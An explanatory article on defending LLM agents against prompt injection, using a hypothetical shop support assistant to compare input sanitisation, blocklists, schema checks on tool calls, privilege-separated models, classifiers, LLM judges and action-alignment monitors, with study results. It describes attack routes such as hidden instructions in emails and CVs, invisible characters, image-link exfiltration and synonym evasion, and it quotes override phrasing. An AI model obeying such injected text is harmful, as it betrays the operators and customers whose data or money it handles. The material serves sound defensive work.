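# Defensive controls against prompt injection: semantic filters, least-privilege API tokens and containerised guardrails

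## What is prompt injection, and where can a control act on it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a chat message, and the model follows them although neither the software's operator nor its user authorised them. The term dates from 2022. In a chatbot that only answers questions, the worst result may be an embarrassing reply. If developers connect the model to a mailbox, a customer database or a payment system, an attacker can use the injected instructions to move data or money.

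Developers use four kinds of control against prompt injection. Ordinary code can check the form of what enters and leaves the model. A semantic filter, usually a second model, classifies text by its meaning and blocks what looks like an injection. Access tokens are the credentials a program presents to other services, and narrow ones limit which operations those services will perform for it. Containers restrict the files, processes and network connections a program can reach. Where each control can help depends on how text travels through the system.

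### How text becomes an action

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. Its model receives text from several sources. The developer writes system instructions, such as a rule that refunds apply only to orders from the last thirty days. A staff member makes a request, such as "answer this morning's emails". The software then fetches the emails, which anyone could have written.

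Before the model runs, the software joins the developer's instructions and any outside text into one sequence, with markers between the parts, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Nothing in that expression separates the developer's tokens from the outside ones, and the markers are tokens too. Developers train models to give priority to whatever follows the system marker. This makes the model more likely to do so but does not guarantee it, as a security boundary must.

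The model requests actions through the same process. The developer describes in the prompt which functions the model may request and what arguments each one takes. When the model's output has the agreed form, such as a request for `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount, the surrounding program parses it, runs the function and appends the result to the sequence. This is a tool call, and a model that works through a task in a loop of tool calls is an agent. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the list of risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project maintains for developers, describes the same loop, in which the output of one model call feeds the next. The model cannot run the function itself, so the developer can add a check between the request and its execution.

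In direct injection, the attacker is a user who types the instructions into the system. In indirect injection, the instructions are in content that the system reads, so the attacker needs no access to the system. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in their CV that tells the model to approve the application. The line can be invisible to the recruiter because, as OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* explains, an injection has to be readable only by the model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that the attack may work without any input from the user. The indirect form matters most for the shop because its assistant has to read emails from strangers.

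### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have met a similar-looking problem before. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and a careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command. A quotation mark in the input can then end the value early, so that the database executes what follows as part of the command. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program first supplies the command with an empty slot:

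`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database parses this and fixes its structure as a read from one table with one condition, and only then inserts the visitor's value. If the input contains SQL keywords, the database treats them as part of an email address, which matches no order.

This works because SQL has a formal grammar that distinguishes values from commands. English does not make this distinction. A developer can put the email between tags and write above it that everything inside is data, but the tags and the warning are part of the same text sequence, and the model's output depends on the whole sequence. In support work, an email can also contain a request that the assistant is meant to handle, such as "Please cancel my order". Whether the assistant should act on it depends on what the request means and who sent it, and a rule about the text's form can't determine either.

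In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argued that security staff who know SQL injection tend to assume prompt injection is similar and expect a similar fix. He thinks it very possible that there will never be one. Detecting injections, training models to prefer instructions over data and marking out the data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not contain. He would rather classify prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program with more authority than they have into using that authority for them. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he describes language models as "inherently confusable".

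David C's argument rests on how models work. It does not establish how often any particular model will fail, and he grants that some techniques, such as marking the data sections, make injection harder. He advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that constrains what the system can do whatever the model outputs, and to avoid using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This advice holds even if models improve a great deal. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Websites adopted SQL widely before most of them had dealt with injection, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

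### A poisoned email, stage by stage

An attacker emails the shop's support address to ask where a parcel is. The email also contains instructions for the assistant to look up customer records and send them to an outside address. The attacker has no account with the shop and no password.

First, the software fetches the email and places its text in the sequence alongside the developer's instructions. Second, the model's next output follows the attacker's passage, but nothing outside the model has changed yet. Third, the program runs the tool call in that output, querying the customer database with the shop's own credential, and adds the records to the sequence. Finally, the data leaves, in this case through a second tool call that sends an email.

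| Stage | Controls that can act there | What they work from |
|---|---|---|
| Text enters | Input validation; a semantic filter on incoming text | The email alone, before it has had any effect |
| Model complies | No external control; training and marking of untrusted text lower the odds | – |
| Tool is called | Validation of the call and its arguments; the limits of the access token; human approval | The requested operation |
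| Data leaves | Checks on the outgoing message and its recipient; a container's network rules | The content and its destination |

As the second row shows, compliance happens inside the model, so an external control has to stop the text beforehand or limit the consequences afterwards. A control on incoming text must recognise an attack from wording that the attacker chose, whereas a control on the tool call can ignore the wording and check whether this assistant should be reading every customer's record for this task.

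In a badly designed shop, the answer to that question makes no difference because the assistant has the permission anyway. An agent is over-privileged when its permissions exceed what its task needs. OWASP attributes the damage such an agent can do to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The shop could make all three mistakes by installing an email extension that can also forward and delete messages, connecting to the database with an identity that can read every customer's file, and letting refunds go out without approval.

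OWASP gives an example similar to the shop's. A personal assistant summarises a user's mail through an extension that can also send mail, and a malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP suggests preventing this with an extension that only reads mail, a read-only credential, or a rule that the user must press "send" on each draft. Limiting the rate of sending would only reduce the damage. The shop cannot adopt all of these measures, because its assistant has to send replies, but it can still stop the assistant from freely choosing recipients and from accessing other customers' records.

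### The OWASP lists of 2025 and 2026

The pairing of filters with restricted credentials comes from OWASP's 2025 guidance on prompt injection. OWASP tells developers to apply semantic filters and string-checking to inputs and outputs. It also tells them to give the application its own API tokens for added functions (an API lets one program request operations from another), and to handle those functions in code instead of giving them to the model. RAND, the American research institute, also includes semantic filters and string-checking in a catalogue of controls and maps them to OWASP's prompt-injection entry.

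"Token" has three meanings in this field. A language model's token is a unit of text. An API token, or access token, is a credential that states or stands for what its holder may do, and "least-privilege API token" uses this sense. In data protection, a token is a meaningless surrogate that replaces a sensitive value, such as a card number, while the real value is kept elsewhere. SC Media lists this "tokenization" among ways to clean data before a model receives it, along with redaction and masking. If a developer pastes an access token into a prompt, the credential becomes a string of text tokens that the model can repeat to anyone. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2026 edition advises against storing secrets in prompts.

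OWASP (2026) published the 2026 edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. Prompt injection stayed first, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Earlier editions were based on practitioners' judgement. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document at length, OWASP this time gave three-quarters of the weight to a community vote and one quarter to 7,714 recorded incidents. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The records came from public vulnerability databases and, according to Respan, a database of harms from AI.

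The vote and the incident data agreed on excessive agency but differed widely on prompt injection, which would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP kept it first because, it argued, a low count reflects the effort spent on defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, or if victims recorded a leak and never traced it to an email. The first-place ranking therefore mostly reflects expert opinion rather than measured frequency.

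The design advice in the new edition does not depend on the answer to that question. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's September announcement that security must assume AI will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable controls around what it can access and do. This is close to the NCSC's position.

### How common injections are on the web

In April 2026, Google published some direct evidence of attackers' activity. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. They looked for phrases typical of known injections, had Google's Gemini model classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and then reviewed the results by hand. They needed all these steps because a naive search turned up mostly harmless text, such as research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

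Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners had planted pranks that change an assistant's tone, while others wanted to add context to AI summaries, get their business recommended over others, or keep AI agents away. A small number of injections were designed to steal data, and others to delete files on the user's machine. The researchers judged these crude and found no significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. But repeated scans showed a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

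Google gave that increase without the underlying counts, so it could reflect a very small number of pages. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and the initial phrase search would miss unusual wording. The archive also contains no private email, which is a larger gap for the shop. The scan counted planted texts but did not test whether any worked. The results make a wave of skilled attacks on the open web in early 2026 look unlikely, but they provide little evidence about the risk to a shop that someone has singled out.

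### What the measurements count

Tests of a control usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker achieves the goal. Counting attempts can give a very different figure from counting cases. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 2%, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate also depends on the point at which the tester declares success. A narrow access token leaves the model as easy to fool as before, so it doesn't change a rate that counts compliance at the second stage, but it may reduce the rate to zero if the test counts stolen records.

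The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a control blocks. When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can block more harmless inputs than attacks. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails, ten of which contain injections, and its filter catches 90% of injections with a false positive rate of 1%. The filter then blocks nine injections and about a hundred harmless emails from customers.

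Task utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the control in place. An attack success rate reported without task utility cannot show whether a defence is usable, because an assistant that refuses to process any email has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate email tasks.

All of these figures depend on who is attacking. Many tests replay a fixed set of injections written before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and revises each attempt based on how the last one went. David C expects real attackers to need this kind of refinement, and therefore advises operators to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

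## What can ordinary code validate before and after the model?

Ordinary code applies fixed rules, so the same text always gets the same decision, and an attacker cannot argue for an exception. But code can test only what a programmer can define exactly, such as a length, a format or a match with a stored string. The shop can run these checks on an email before the model reads it and on the model's output.

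### Checks on incoming text

The first checks concern size and file type. In its checklist, *llm application security canvas v2.3*, the security consultancy WithSecure tells developers to validate the length, format, language and character set of inputs for their particular use. The shop's assistant needs the text of an email and perhaps a photograph of a broken kettle, so the program can reject spreadsheets and 200-page attachments. These limits reduce the places where an attacker can put an injection and stop a sender from burying the developer's instructions under a mass of text, but they don't recognise injections.

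Next, the program decodes the email, because mail software encodes messages for transport and a search of the encoded form would miss words that appear only after decoding. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can represent the same visible text in several ways. For example, é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such variants to one form, so that a later search finds a word however the sender's software stored it. It does not merge letters from different alphabets that look alike.

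*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised text, logging every character that normalisation dropped and raising an alert if any are control characters. It also recommends running the checks before the text is split into tokens, because otherwise the model may receive something different from what was checked.

The program then removes characters that a human reader would not see and neutralises text that could pass for instructions or formatting. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening AI assistants, does this in five steps. It replaces control characters with a visible placeholder, then deletes characters that reverse the direction of text, then deletes zero-width characters. Next, it labels any line that starts like a role marker, such as "system:", as user content. Finally, it inserts a zero-width character to break up code fences, the rows of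 backticks that could end the quoted block around the untrusted text. This step has to come after the deletion of zero-width characters, which would otherwise undo it. *enclawed* does not claim to provide complete protection.

An HTML email can also hide text, for instance in a comment or in white letters on a white background. A program can remove the hidden text, but it has to work out the final colours and sizes to do so reliably.

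*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models would follow instructions hidden in invisible characters. The models answered trivia questions that contained hidden instructions to give a different answer, and Graves graded 8,308 outputs. Without tools, no model followed the hidden instruction in more than 16.9% of cases. When the models could run Python code, which let them decode the characters, the rate rose to 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.1% to 20.6% for GPT-5.2. However, the high rates depended on hints in the prompt about the hidden text. Without hints, models complied in 0–11% of cases with tools and in at most 1.1% without them. A stranger who emails the shop cannot edit the assistant's system prompt, so the lower figures are closer to the shop's situation.

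Removing these characters takes little computation, but Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character breaks some emoji and some text in Indic scripts, because both use zero-width joiners. Since *enclawed* deletes these joiners, a shop with customers who write in Hindi would need a narrower rule.

### Why a list of forbidden phrases is not enough

The last input check compares the cleaned text with a list of patterns, usually written as regular expressions, which are formulas that each describe a set of strings. The list catches copies of known attacks with very little computation, but it cannot cover every way of phrasing the same instruction. A ten-word instruction with three interchangeable synonyms for each word has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, not counting reorderings and translations.

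The programmer could write broader patterns, but these also match ordinary emails. A customer whose missing parcel has turned up might well write "Please ignore my previous message." *Gandalf the Red*, by Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) at the security vendor Lakera, counts such false alarms by session instead of by message, treating a legitimate user's session as spoilt if the defence blocks any message in it. With a 1% false positive rate per message and independent errors, about 10% of ten-message conversations would have at least one message blocked.

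*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams hid a secret in a model's instructions and other teams tried to extract it. Many defenders used lists of forbidden words, and one of the winning attack teams got past them partly by using synonyms. The phrases that are easiest to list may also be becoming less effective in attacks. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) reports that stock phrases telling a model to ignore its instructions no longer reliably worked on the newer models tested.

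### Checks on a tool call

The shop can check tool calls much more strictly than emails, because it decides which functions exist and what a valid request looks like. SC Media reports that OWASP encourages developers to define the expected output format and check it automatically, partly because a mismatch can reveal that an injection has changed the model's behaviour.

A schema is a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values. For refunds, it could be:

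```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"},
    "amount_pence": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10000},
    "reason": {"enum": ["damaged", "wrong_item", "late", "missing", "unwanted"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_pence", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This requires an eight-digit order number, an amount of up to £100 and one of five reasons. The last line forbids any additional fields. The program checks each call against the schema before it runs `issue_refund`:

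| Order number | Amount | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| all orders | £20 | damaged | Rejected: not eight digits |
| 10482213 | £4,000 | damaged | Rejected: above the limit |
| 10482213 | £60 | customer is upset | Rejected: not a listed reason |
| 10482213 | £60 | damaged | Accepted |

Suppose the fourth call results from an injection in an email, and the customer's kettle arrived intact. The schema accepts the call because every field is valid. To catch it, the shop would need rules on whether this sender is owed this refund, which depend on order details that aren't in the schema. Schema validation also covers only one call at a time, so a hundred separate refunds of £100 would pass.

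The developer can narrow the arguments further. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a call's arguments against a contract, such as a list of allowed payees. A stricter option is for the shop to leave the payee out of the function and have its own code refund the card that paid. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian apply the same idea to web addresses. They recommend that the model supply only an event's identifier, which the application checks and uses to construct the address.

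They also tested putting such a rule in the prompt instead of in code. Their test application was a concert assistant that could fetch web pages. Its prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack on all seven models. They then planted an instruction in a concert review that the assistant would read, and ran ten trials per model. Llama 3.3 70B fetched the forbidden address in all ten, while the other six models never did. In an earlier test without the list, Llama had done so in six of ten trials, but they also changed the attack text between the tests, so the list may not have made things worse. Application code that checked each address against the same list before fetching it would have refused all ten requests.

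### Links and images in replies

Some model output does harm when software displays it. Many chat interfaces display an image referenced in the model's reply by requesting it from the address given. If an injection makes the model put customer data into that address, the request sends the data to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. A link can do the same if the user follows it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists both routes among the risks of a retailer's support chatbot.

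WithSecure advises developers to block links, scripts and images in model output unless an allow-list permits them. It also recommends a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser, for example to limit where images may come from. Such a policy can protect staff who read the assistant's drafts on the shop's website, but it has no effect on a customer's mail program. The shop's code therefore has to remove images from outgoing replies and permit only links to the shop's own pages.

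### Typed values as a barrier

With the checks described so far, the model that calls the tools still reads the attacker's words. Developers can avoid this by using two models. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in a form with fixed fields. Ordinary code checks the form before it reaches a privileged model, which has tools but never sees the email.

For the shop, the form might contain an order number, a date and one of five categories. A choice of five categories conveys log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, and an eight-digit number conveys about 27. More importantly, the developer decides in advance what each value means. An attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can make it report "damaged" instead of "late", but cannot add an instruction to forward the customer database.

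Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow four types to cross the barrier: integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They also limit the length of lists, since a long enough series of values could encode text. For the same reason, a developer should limit the number of digits in a number. They built three agents with and without the barrier:

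| Agent | Tasks completed, without → with barrier | Attack success, without → with barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The attacks were fixed texts, which are normally a weak test, but here the zeros follow from the design because the privileged model never receives the injected words. The barrier does not stop false information, however. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, and a dishonest review can still get a 10. The agent uses the median score, which limits the influence of any single review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that searches files for invoices. An attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have done the same by submitting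 a real invoice.

The bug-fixing result shows that a form can hurt performance when a task depends on wording. That agent's form gave a bug category and the location of suspicious code, whereas the original reports described in prose what had gone wrong. With the form, the agent succeeded about a third less often, and settling on a form took considerable testing.

Some of the shop's tasks also require the customer's text. If a customer asks whether a kettle will run from a boat's 12-volt supply, none of the five categories conveys the question. Summarising or translating a complaint requires its text too. The quarantined model could draft the reply, and the privileged model could send it without reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection can still alter such a draft, so someone or something has to check it before it goes out.

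### The April 2026 test of nine defences

Exact matching is most useful when the string to be protected is known in advance. If the assistant's instructions contain a password, code can search every response for it and block any match. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested this control alongside the usual alternatives. Most of its authors work at Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper advises organisations to restrict sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until tools such as Swept AI's have verified the systems' defences.

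The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off. Its system prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. The attacker was a second program, also running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had access only to the target's responses. In each round it sent ten prompts, scored the responses, and used the five best prompts and the target's responses to write the next ten. It drew on more than 40 strategies.

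A response scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's name and 0.05 for each copied run of at least seven words from the system prompt, up to a total of 1.00. Any score above zero counted as a leak. Each defence first ran for 25 rounds. Longer campaigns followed, which stopped at a score of 0.9 or after 500 rounds.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Full disclosure within the first 25 rounds |
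| Input patterns plus a model that screens for injections | Reached 0.9 in round 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | Reached 0.9 in round 49 |
| Tags marking user text as data | Reached 0.9 in round 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | Reached 0.9 in round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Reached 0.9 in round 277 |
| Output filter | No leak in 500 rounds |
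| All defences combined | No leak in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks; worst score 0.10 |

The long campaigns revealed failures that a short test would have missed. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst score was 0.05 after 25 rounds but later reached 0.95. Scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. The paper gives one long campaign for each defence that broke, so the exact order of those defences may be partly due to chance.

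The two configurations that had not leaked were each run three more times for 500 rounds, and again neither leaked. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

They also attacked three undefended models with default safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach 0.90, with all three secrets in one response. The paper attributes the delay to Claude's greater resistance. But each model was its own attacker, so Claude may have been a less effective attacker.

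### How far the result reaches

Deep and colleagues conclude that deterministic code must enforce security boundaries, because a model under attack cannot reliably do so. The failures of the prompt-based defences support their claim about the model. The output filter's perfect score is weaker evidence for deterministic code than it looks, because the filter blocked responses that contained substrings of the system prompt and the scorer checked for almost the same thing. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both miss paraphrased and encoded disclosures, so a secret leaked in either form would pass the filter and be scored as no leak.

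The 2024 contest used a stricter test, in which attackers had to submit the correct secret, so a disguised disclosure counted as a success. Attackers broke all 44 accepted defences at least once, including the three winners, whose filters searched for the secret and some altered forms of it. The contest used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, now old models, but the weakness of exact matching does not depend on the model's age. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) reports an automated attack that got past an exact search of the output for a password but failed when a second model judged whether the output gave the password away.

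In the test without the output filter, the worst score was 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so no response contained a complete secret in plain form, but the remaining defences did leak the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions. In that one campaign, input checks and prompt rules together protected the secrets, although each had failed alone. Deep and colleagues describe these layers as a way to limit severity, not as a substitute for the filter.

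A larger limit is that the filter only had to catch a short list of strings that should never appear in any response. A developer who follows the authors' advice to keep secrets out of prompts has no such strings to protect. Few of the shop's harmful outcomes involve a fixed string. A customer's home address belongs in a reply to that customer but is a data breach in a reply to someone else. The refund for the intact kettle contains the same text as a legitimate one. A filter on the final answer would also miss data that had already left through a tool call.

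## How does a semantic filter recognise an injection?

A semantic filter works from meaning, so it can catch an injection whose wording is not on any list. Some filters compare an email with past attacks, and some compare it with a description of an attack. Others ignore the wording and compare the agent's next action with what the user asked for. The choice of method affects how much the filter costs to run and how many harmless emails it blocks.

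### Similarity to known attacks

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sets out how to build a filter from this. The developer collects known attacks, embeds each one and stores the vectors in a database. When an email arrives, the program embeds it with the same model and compares the result with the stored vectors, for example by cosine similarity:

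cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the highest value passes a threshold, the program flags the email. The developer can add newly discovered attacks to the database without retraining anything.

This filter needs only the email and the database, and it runs quickly. It can catch a paraphrase that pattern matching would miss. But as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points out, the filter cannot catch an attack whose meaning is unlike everything in the database. A one-sentence injection in a long email may also barely change the email's vector.

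*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) uses embeddings without a store of attacks. Its method, ZEDD, measures the distance between an injected prompt and a clean version of the same prompt, and treats a large shift in meaning as a sign of injection. The test data included a clean version of each injected prompt, but the shop has only the email it received.

### Classifiers trained on labelled text

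A classifier is a model that learns from examples labelled harmless or malicious. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025, and Meta's *prompt guard* page still presents it as the updated model. The larger version has 86 million parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary processor. It computes one number for "benign" (b) and one for "malicious" (m), and a standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

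score = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eᵇ)

In the examples on Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a blunt demand to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000.

Meta's documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* defines a text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version also had an "injection" label, for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LlamaFirewall* that the broader label produced too many false alarms without knowledge of the user's intent or the application's purpose.

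The shop has the same difficulty. Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* page, which documents the first version, advised developers to apply the stricter filter to third-party content because they would not expect anything like a prompt there. Customers' emails are third-party content but full of requests.

Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in a private English test at a false positive rate of 1%. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at eBay on 47,611 examples, in which it caught 1.2% of attacks at the same false positive rate. The two tests used very different attacks. Meta's contained explicit attempts to override instructions, while about 86% of the attacks in the eBay test came from BIPIA, a set of indirect injections in external content. Many of these probably just state a task, which Prompt Guard 2 is not designed to detect. *Where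 Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a much smaller test, where the classifier flagged all three blunt test phrases but none of 19 attack files.

### What a score means

The developer turns the score into a decision by choosing a threshold. For example, *RAISED* (2026) runs Prompt Guard 2 on every tool response and, if the score for "safe" falls below 0.5, replaces the entire response with a notice that data was omitted. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

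Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones that no operator could use, so *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends also measuring performance at low false positive rates. In the eBay test, Prompt Guard 2's AUROC of 0.757 made it look more useful than the 1.2% figure did.

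A score of 0.9 also need not mean a 90% chance of an attack. Developers can adjust scores to match observed frequencies more closely. In temperature scaling, they convert the score to log-odds z, divide by a constant T fitted on labelled examples, and convert back:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

This preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot help detect an attack that the classifier scored below harmless emails. At the default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 2 missed 93.2% of the attacks in the eBay test. The missed attacks had an average score of about 0.01, so a slightly lower threshold would not have helped much.

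### Long emails, other languages and images

Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. If the program cuts a longer text at that limit, the filter never receives the rest. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cut its attack files at this length, which may have caused some of the misses. Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and check each one.

Splitting a long text into pieces can raise the false-alarm rate and hide an injection. Suppose the program divides an 8,000-token email thread into 20 pieces of 450 tokens, each overlapping the next by 50, and flags the thread if it flags any piece. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and these errors are independent, it would flag about 18% of harmless threads this long. The overlap keeps any passage of up to 50 tokens whole in at least one piece, but an injection spread over several paragraphs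 may look harmless in each piece.

Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in English and seven other languages, including Hindi and Thai. It used machine translations of the English test, which may not resemble what a native speaker would write. The smaller 22-million-parameter version, which has no multilingual pretraining, had an AUROC of 0.995 in English and 0.942 on the multilingual set. The larger version scored 0.995 on both.

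A text filter does not process writing inside an image, such as a customer's photograph of a broken kettle. When Meta released LlamaFirewall, the toolkit that includes Prompt Guard 2, Chennabasappa and colleagues listed support for images and audio as future work. A developer can extract the text from an image or transcribe a recording and filter the result, but the main model may process something that the extraction or transcription missed.

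### Asking a language model

Instead of training a classifier, the developer can ask a general language model to judge the email. The guardrail prompt in *INFUSE* (2026) instructs the judge to reply with one word, "malicious" or "benign". Lan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a probability, a decision and a short reason. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.5 missed 17.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13.0% of harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 10.0% of harmless texts but missed most attacks, so GPT-5.5 was a much better detector on this material.

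A judge model's performance depends on the instructions it gets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four judge prompts on the same 10,054 texts. One caught 11% of indirect injections with a false positive rate of 1.4%, and another caught 93% with a rate of 18.9%. The prompt's wording thus acts as a kind of threshold, but it is hard to adjust in small steps.

Lan and colleagues also used the judge as a second stage, sending it only the texts on which a faster classifier was unsure. To reduce missed attacks to 1%, they had to send it about 92% of all inputs, and the combined system still blocked over 40% of harmless ones, partly because they had set the judge to prioritise avoiding misses over almost everything else. The classifier's confidence was also a poor guide to which emails needed a second look, because it could be confident and wrong.

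The judge model has to process the attacker's text, so an injection may work on it too. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) raises this objection to language-model guardrails in general.

Known-answer detection uses a model's susceptibility to injection to detect injected text. The filter gives a test model a small task with a known answer, such as repeating a random code word, and appends the email being checked. If the code word is missing from the output, something in the email has probably diverted the model, and the filter flags the email. The test model has no tools, so diverting it does no harm. DataSentinel, a detector from 2025, fine-tunes the test model so that injected text diverts it more easily.

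This method needs no store of past attacks and requires one extra model call with a short output. However, it only measures whether the email disrupts one model's performance on one task. An injection could affect the main model without disrupting the planted task, and a customer's ordinary request might disrupt that task.

### Removing the suspect passage

If the shop discards every flagged email, a customer whose flagged email contains a real question gets no answer. A removal filter tries to delete the injection and keep the question. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DataFilter, which takes the user's instruction and the outside text and returns the text without the injected content. It should reduce the poisoned email about a parcel to the customer's question.

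Deciding what to keep requires knowing what the text is for, which a staff instruction such as "answer this morning's emails" barely specifies. The filter also has to generate the cleaned email token by token, which takes longer than a one-word verdict. In a simulated test by Copty and colleagues, agents protected by DataFilter fully refused 66% of malicious requests, compared with 44% without it. They completed 90% of legitimate requests, compared with 97% without it.

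### Comparing the action with the request

The last kind of check examines what the agent does. AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of LlamaFirewall, uses a large model to judge whether the agent's steps so far have strayed from the user's request. It can catch an innocently worded injection, provided the resulting action looks out of place.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in areas such as office work and banking. They applied the guardrails to stored records of ten models' runs:

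| Guardrail | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

All the attacks used the same template, and Chennabasappa and colleagues call them a narrow class. Prompt Guard 2 would probably do worse against more varied attacks. AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks than Prompt Guard 2 but also interrupted about one in ten of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded.

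Task Shield checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goals. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call must have come from the outside text.

All three use the request to determine what the agent should be doing. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 78 papers and finds that existing defences largely overlook tasks in which the agent is supposed to base its action on what it finds. Most benchmarks specify the whole task in the prompt, which favours defences that ignore outside text. The shop's assistant has one of these overlooked tasks. Staff told it to answer a customer's email, and it was the customer who asked, in that email, for a £60 refund on order 10482213. The assistant might still issue that refund with the staff's request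 hidden, and MELON would then flag a legitimate action.

### What filtering costs

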